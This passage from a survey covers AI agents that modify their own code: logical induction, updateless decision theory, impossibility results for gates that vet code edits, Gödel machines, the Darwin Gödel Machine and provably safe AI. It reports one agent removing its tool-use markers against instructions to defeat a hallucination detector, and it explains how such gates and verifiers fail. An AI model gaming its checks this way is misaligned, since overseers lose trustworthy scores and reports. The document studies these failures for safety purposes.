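The agent is certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision but may not know them exactly, and this prevents a contradiction. Let L be the self-referring sentence from an earlier section, "this agent gives L a probability below one half". P(L) can't be below one half, since the agent would then know that L is true. It can't be above one half either, since the agent would then know that L is false, so P(L) is exactly one half. The agent knows that P(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it is undecided whether P(L) is below one half.

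Christiano and his co-authors proved that probabilities satisfying the principle exist. These probabilities can also assign 1 to every theorem of PA, but then no program can compute them, even roughly. Suppose a program always came within 0.1 of the right value, and let M be the sentence "this program outputs a value below one half for M". PA can verify the program's calculation, so it can prove or refute M. If the output is below one half, M is a theorem and its probability is 1. Otherwise PA refutes M and its probability is 0. Either way, the output is wrong by at least one half.

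The principle also isn't quite a principle of trust. An agent that trusts its own judgement should presumably think that if it gives a sentence a probability of at least one half, the sentence is at least as likely to be true as false. L is a counterexample, because L is certainly false given that P(L) is at least one half.

### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced logical induction in 2016. It produces probabilities that a program can compute and that improve as the program runs longer. We can picture them as market prices, where a share in a sentence φ pays 1 if φ turns out to be true, and today's price is today's probability. The probabilities qualify as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues explain that a bookmaker who knows more mathematics than the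 agent can always win money from it, so the agent should only be expected to avoid losses that are easy to inflict.

Trust in later beliefs follows from the same standard. If today's price for φ were reliably below the market's estimate of next week's price, a trader could buy today and sell next week, over and over. A logical inductor's prices can't allow this indefinitely, so in the long run its current estimate agrees with its estimate of what it will later believe.

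There is also a version that resembles the trust premise. Choose a threshold p, and let w be a weight that is 0 if the later probability of φ is at most p, rises gradually just above p, and then stays at 1. For any efficiently generated series of sentences, today's expectations satisfy

E(φ × w) ≥ p × E(w) − ε,

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the error ε shrinks to zero over time. Roughly, if the agent learned only that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would already give φ a probability of about p or more. The gradual weight is there because of sentences like L, which exploit a sharp threshold.

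Logical inductors that learn the theorems of PA also come to trust PA. For any computable limit, however fast it grows, they eventually become nearly certain that PA has no contradiction up to that limit. They reach this confidence from experience, without the long proofs of Con(n) described in the section on budgets. Their probability for the full consistency statement, Con, never approaches 0 or 1.

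This approach is the most convincing computable way around Löb's theorem, because the agent trusts the conclusions of later reasoning that it can't yet carry out. But its guarantees hold only in the limit and don't specify how large ε is on any given day, so an engineer can't use them to show that a particular handover is safe to within one chance in a million. The published algorithm always halts, but it was designed to show that such probabilities exist and is far too slow for practical use.

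### Will an agent want to change itself?

An agent that trusts its later beliefs may still want to change its later decisions. Demski and colleagues study this for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self when given the chance.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which means they evaluate each act using the probabilities they had before making any observations. An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses one act at a time, while an agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy (an act for every possible observation) in a single calculation.

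The result for UDT 1.1 needs just a fairness assumption, that a policy's value depends only on how it makes the agent behave. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, since an agent that plans everything at once never has to trust a later decision.

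UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, red is the better choice, even though choosing green both times would pay more. Such an agent might want to rewire itself. One theorem assumes that problems like this don't arise, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

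In the most interesting theorem, the agent reasons about how its later self decides. Suppose the valve program can rewrite itself today so that it will open a certain valve tomorrow. Here is the argument that it has no reason to do so.

1. Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to, if it will open the valve tomorrow anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary act today and any act tomorrow.
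3. The program knows that tomorrow it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, and it expects that rule to pick tomorrow's half of the best combination.
4. So some ordinary act today is worth at least as much as the rewiring.

The program only needs to know how it will choose its later action, not which action it will choose. A line of increasingly capable successors would require this kind of trust. But step 3 depends on strong assumptions. Demski and colleagues admit that the agent has to know how good its later choice will be before knowing what it is. The step also assumes that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation.

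The theorem has two further limits. It shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so the agent could still drop a safeguard when it is indifferent about doing so. The guarantee also preserves whatever goals the agent has, good or bad.

Demski and colleagues call their proofs mathematical sketches and don't give an algorithm. The agent has to estimate its own estimates, and the 2013 framework for doing this isn't computationally feasible. Logical induction would be the natural replacement, but UDT relies on the agent's earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto specified a version of UDT for logical inductors but didn't derive a theorem about self-modification from it. The 2025 paper conjectures that extra conditions on the probabilities would be enough.

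The table compares all of these options. "Machine check" means checking a finished argument for trust, which is usually much easier than finding one.

| Option | What the agent can establish | Why Löb's theorem doesn't block it | Machine check | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker successor | What W proves is true, for a finite part W of PA | The trusted theory is a different one | Yes, by ordinary proof checking | Theories get weaker, and the number of handovers has a limit |
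| Endless chain | The next theory is consistent | Each theory is different, and PA can't prove that the chain never ends | Yes | Artificial axioms, and no exact copies |
| Parametric polymorphism | The successor is safe for κ decisions | Each use of trust lowers κ by one | Yes | No proof that κ is above 0, and a poor fit for goals to achieve |
| Willard's theories | This theory has no contradiction, in a restricted form of proof | The derivability conditions fail | Yes | No free multiplication, and limits on lemmas |
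| Artemov's scheme | For each text, PA proves that it isn't a contradiction | It isn't the sentence Con | Yes, but a fake recipe also passes | Doesn't cover proofs that the agent hasn't seen |
| Probabilistic reflection | The agent's own probabilities, to any precision | The agent never knows them exactly | No program can compute the probabilities | Not a general principle of trust |
| Logical induction | Later beliefs are reliable, up to a shrinking error | Trust is approximate and comes from experience | Probabilities are computable, but far too slowly for practical use | No known error on any given day |
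| UDT results | Self-modification is never strictly better | The agent compares expected values and needs no proof of safety | The proofs are sketches, with no algorithm | Strong assumptions about self-knowledge, and no protection against bad goals |

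## Checking changes an agent makes to its own code

An agent that edits its own code produces many slightly modified successors. Many systems decide whether to install each one using a gate, a procedure that automatically accepts or rejects each proposed edit. The gate may be a test suite, a second model that reviews the edit, or a proof checker. The gate has to stop and give an answer, even though the edited agent may run for years.

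*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can be right about every edit. The proof uses only old techniques. The paper's contribution is a simple model that shows exactly which guarantees fail and which hold.

### A candidate that does the opposite

In this model, each agent is a program. The true score J(p) of a program p is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when given input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program q is an improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

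To defeat the gate, we need a program that can refer to its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem supplies one.

**Recursion theorem.** Let f be a procedure that always halts and turns any program into another program. Then there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does.

The proof resembles that of the diagonal lemma. For any program x, let d(x) be the program "run x on x's own text, treat the output as a program, and run that". We can write d(x) down mechanically, even if x never halts. Let m be a program that computes f(d(x)) from x, and let e be d(m). By the definition of d, e runs m on m's own text, which produces f(d(m)), and then runs the result. Since d(m) is e, that result is f(e).

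Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let f(e) be the program "run the gate on the proposal to replace p with e, then output 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects". By the recursion theorem, some program q behaves exactly as f(q) does.

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

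A check on code changes can be sound, meaning it never accepts a bad program, but then it rejects at least one good program. A designer who cares most about safety will prefer that mistake to accepting a bad program.

The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as some behaviours score higher than others. In the chemical plant, the candidate could flood a tank if the gate accepts it and run the valves perfectly if the gate rejects it.

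Much of this was already known. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide a property of programs that depends only on their behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. For a fixed p, "improves on p" is such a property. Moser and colleagues concede that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's, but argue that they add an explicit bad candidate, a result about search, and conditions under which the guarantees hold again. Their claim to have added the explicit candidate seems the weakest, because a standard proof of Rice's theorem uses Kleene's theorem to build the same sort of program.

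### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

Perhaps the gate could search a list of proposed edits and install any one that is an improvement, without having to judge every edit. Moser and colleagues let such a gate read the code that generates the list. They require only that it never return a bad proposal and that it return something whenever the list contains an improvement.

The searcher fails on a list that begins with a program q and continues with endless copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this same list and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If the searcher picks a copy of p, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

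Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. For any given pair, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips. A deterministic program could try them all (about a million for 20 flips) and accept if the gate accepts with probability at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist.

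Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write the bad candidate deliberately, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also tends to become less effective over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions and any reviewer comments. Giving the gate a memory doesn't help either, because each state of that memory has its own bad candidate.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop, though the person may still decide incorrectly.

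### What time limits restore

Gates used in practice have time limits. Suppose a program succeeds only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate tests at most B proposals, each generated within a fixed number of steps. The gate can then run the current agent, generate and run proposals one at a time, and return the first that scores higher than the current agent under these limits. If generating a proposal and running a program are each limited to one million steps, testing 100 proposals takes at most 201 million simulated steps, with one million for the current agent and two million for each proposal.

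This gate always halts. It returns only proposals that improve the bounded score, and it finds one if any is generated in time. The contrary candidate is no longer a problem, because to do the opposite of what the gate decides, it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps. It therefore times out and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The limits can also vary, provided the gate can compute them in advance.

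Moser and colleagues extend this to agents that interact with an environment, provided that the actions, observations and steps are finite in number and all probabilities and rewards are computable fractions. With ten possible observations at each of six steps, the gate must evaluate up to a million histories. If rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, no program can always tell whether one score is higher than another, but the gate can still work by accepting only edits that score higher by a clear margin.

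All these guarantees apply to the bounded score, which can rise while the true score falls. For example, suppose an agent has six tasks and the true score counts every task it eventually solves. The first version solves all six, but always just after the time limit. Each update then makes the agent fast enough to solve one of these tasks within the limit, but unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved late | Failed | Solved at all (true score) |
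|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and the agent can then solve only half of the tasks. This happens without anyone trying to fool the gate and without any program referring to itself.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the tasks are for. A valve program's correct decision is useless if it comes after the tank has overflowed, so version 3 is the best of the four for that purpose. If late answers are still useful, Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would count the late successes. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

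Their Lean 4 formalisation covers the theorems on gates, searchers and bounded search. The results on randomised gates, interactive agents and falling true scores have only ordinary written proofs, though these are short and easy to follow.

### Demanding a proof with each edit

A gate can be sound if it gives up completeness, so a natural design is to accept an edit only if it comes with a proof, in some theory T, that the edit is an improvement. The gate only has to check the proof, so it always halts, and it is sound if T is sound.

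This design can accept the contrary candidate, a program q that runs the gate on one particular proof and does the opposite of what the gate decides. A sound gate rejects that proof, so q outputs 1. The record of this run is a longer proof that q improves on a program that outputs 0, and the gate can accept q based on that longer proof.

But the gate misses infinitely many improvements. Let p search for a contradiction in T and output 1 if it finds one, and let q output 1 immediately. If T is consistent, p runs forever and scores 0, so q is better. Proving this in T would mean proving that p never finds a contradiction, which is Con. By Gödel's second theorem, T has no such proof, so the gate rejects q no matter how clever the proposer is. Adding irrelevant lines to either program gives infinitely many more examples.

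*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a whole agent designed around a gate of this kind. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it may assume about the environment, and the utility function it should maximise, such as the expected total of its future rewards. The search produces programs that would rewrite the machine, each paired with a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that doing so at a certain time has higher expected utility than carrying on as before. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the gate.

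An agent that leaves its code unchanged for now keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better than carrying on as before therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for a later rewrite. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal.

His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument also needs them to be sound. A machine with consistent but false axioms about its tanks could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are sound. If the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, the Löbian obstacle may prevent the original machine from approving the rewrite at all.

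Schmidhuber anticipated the objection from Rice's theorem and replied that the theorem is about functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a machine with a limited lifetime will encounter only a limited number of events. A time limit avoids the objection in much the same way. He added that the machine needs to prove only which option is better, not how good each one is. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes.

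Finding the first proof is a bigger practical problem. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, giving each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from a set of ten, its share is about one part in 10²⁰. The search could take on the order of 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber's optimality result for the searcher leaves out this factor because it stays constant as problems get harder. The machine may later replace the searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the proof that permits the replacement.

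So it is not surprising that nobody has built a useful Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published work towards an implementation in 2012. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* records a recommended grant of $36,750 for Ramana Kumar to study agents that modify themselves only when they know the change is an improvement. The self-updating system he and Fallenstein described would have been a step in that direction, but they left building it for later. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a design based on Kleene's theorem and argues that the design inherits the Gödel machine's guarantee, with the axioms and utility function supplied from outside.

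Milawa, the proof assistant that can replace its own checker, is probably the closest thing to a working example. Every replacement requires a proof of the same narrow property, so nobody has to formalise what it would mean for Milawa to be better.

### Replacing proofs with tests

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as out of reach until agents based on large language models arrived. Those agents made self-rewriting practical by dropping the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent that uses one language model and confuse an agent that uses another. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), instead tries each change and measures the result.

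The DGM starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyses the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agents' language models stay fixed. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to edit their code and for the SWE-bench tests described below, and o3-mini for the Polyglot tests.

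After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python projects. The original agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent made all the edits, the gains soon levelled off. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

These gains carried over to another benchmark and another model, so they didn't come only from fitting the tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the model used during the run, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%.

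The DGM's gate is unsound by design. It accepts agents that score worse than their parents, because a bad change sometimes leads to a good one later, and two such agents are among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. This is sensible for a search in a sandbox but would be reckless for a program already running a plant. The scores also measure only coding. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports finding that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues list this as a key assumption.

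A second experiment shows how an agent can defeat its gate. The language model sometimes made up both a tool call and its result. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent log special markers whenever it really used a tool, then looked for imitations of those markers in the model's ordinary text. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The cheating occurred even though the detection code was hidden from the agents while they edited themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that it was more common when the code wasn't hidden.

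Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. These results are weak evidence about which gate works best, because the systems used different language models and the standard error with 60 tasks is five or six percentage points.

A benchmark gain can also come from faster search rather than an ability to repair more programs. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of searching for repairs to small Boolean programs. With eight inputs and full permission to edit, blind search needed an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier, while a search that learned from counterexamples averaged 10.42 and never needed more than 35. On a test that allowed 35 calls, the second method would score 100% and blind search about 1.6%, even though both can eventually repair the same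 2,187 programs. Giving the agent permission to edit more of the program did expand what it could repair, which Lu showed by proving that no repair allowed under the old permissions could reach the new target.

A gate that accepts edits based on tests instead of proofs should at least limit how often it accepts useless ones. If an agent tests 100 useless edits and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. To keep that risk below 5% for the whole series, the gate could use tests that each give a useless edit a 0.05% chance of passing. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit of this kind on the whole series of edits and separate the search for edits from the tests that confirm them. A stricter limit means more testing or more missed improvements. Their experiments are numerical and synthetic, so they don't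 show how well this works for a real coding agent.

Self-editing systems from 2026 still rely mostly on tests and fixed rules. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can't edit the code that grades it. The system rejects any edit that changes a protected file by even one byte, and holds suspiciously large gains for review. Even so, two of the verifiers its operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses Lean to check the theorems that the agent proves, but not the changes that the agent makes to its own workflow. General agents that must prove each edit useful before installing it have been proposed, but no one seems to have built one yet.

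### What the proof is about

Requiring a proof wouldn't have caught the agent that removed its markers. Its score really was 2.0, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of that. The mistake was in the specification, the formal statement of what the designers wanted.

The valve program has the same weakness. If its gate requires a proof that no tank will overflow, a rewrite that never opens an inlet valve passes, and so does one that drains every tank into the river. The engineers can add requirements about supply and drainage, but only if they think of them. The proof also applies to the real plant only if the axioms describe it accurately.

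The disagreement about "provably safe" AI is mostly about how serious this limitation is. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the case for proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people could let a powerful, untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, then run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof. However intelligent the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. They want to extend this approach to hardware, with chips that run only code proven to meet specified requirements.

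David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The framework has a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The certificate can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification won't give strong guarantees about the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and for many of the dangers people worry about most, nobody has a model accurate enough to connect the symbols to what would happen. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, we would need to predict what an unfamiliar molecule does inside a human body. We would also need precise measurements of the starting conditions, and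 regular inspections to confirm that the hardware still matches its description in the proof.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025). Proponents of the approach have always described its guarantees as relative to a world model, so the fact that the model isn't the world doesn't refute their claims. The main question is whether people can build adequate models for the cases that matter.

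Engineers can prove that a tank won't overflow without predicting the flow through a pipe. If their model includes every flow up to the most the pipe can carry, the proof also covers the actual flow. This approach doesn't work for the DNA synthesiser, because a model that allowed for every possible effect of an unfamiliar molecule would make the synthesiser refuse almost everything. Dickson seems right about cases like that, at least for now, but his argument is much weaker against proofs about software, or about machines whose physics we understand well.

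Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would make proofs easy to produce looks more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2023. Language-model agents wrote most of the large Lean development on programs with limited proof budgets in about two months. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove, and people still had to design that project's definitions and theorem statements.

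Self-editing makes the specification harder to maintain. If the agent can edit the specification, it can make any change pass, so the gate has to protect the specification as *Infinity Machine* protects its grading code. But a protected specification can still go out of date. If the plant adds a seventh tank and the specification covers only six, the valve program can prove that an edit meets the specification even if the edit floods the new tank. Someone outside the program has to notice and write the missing requirement.
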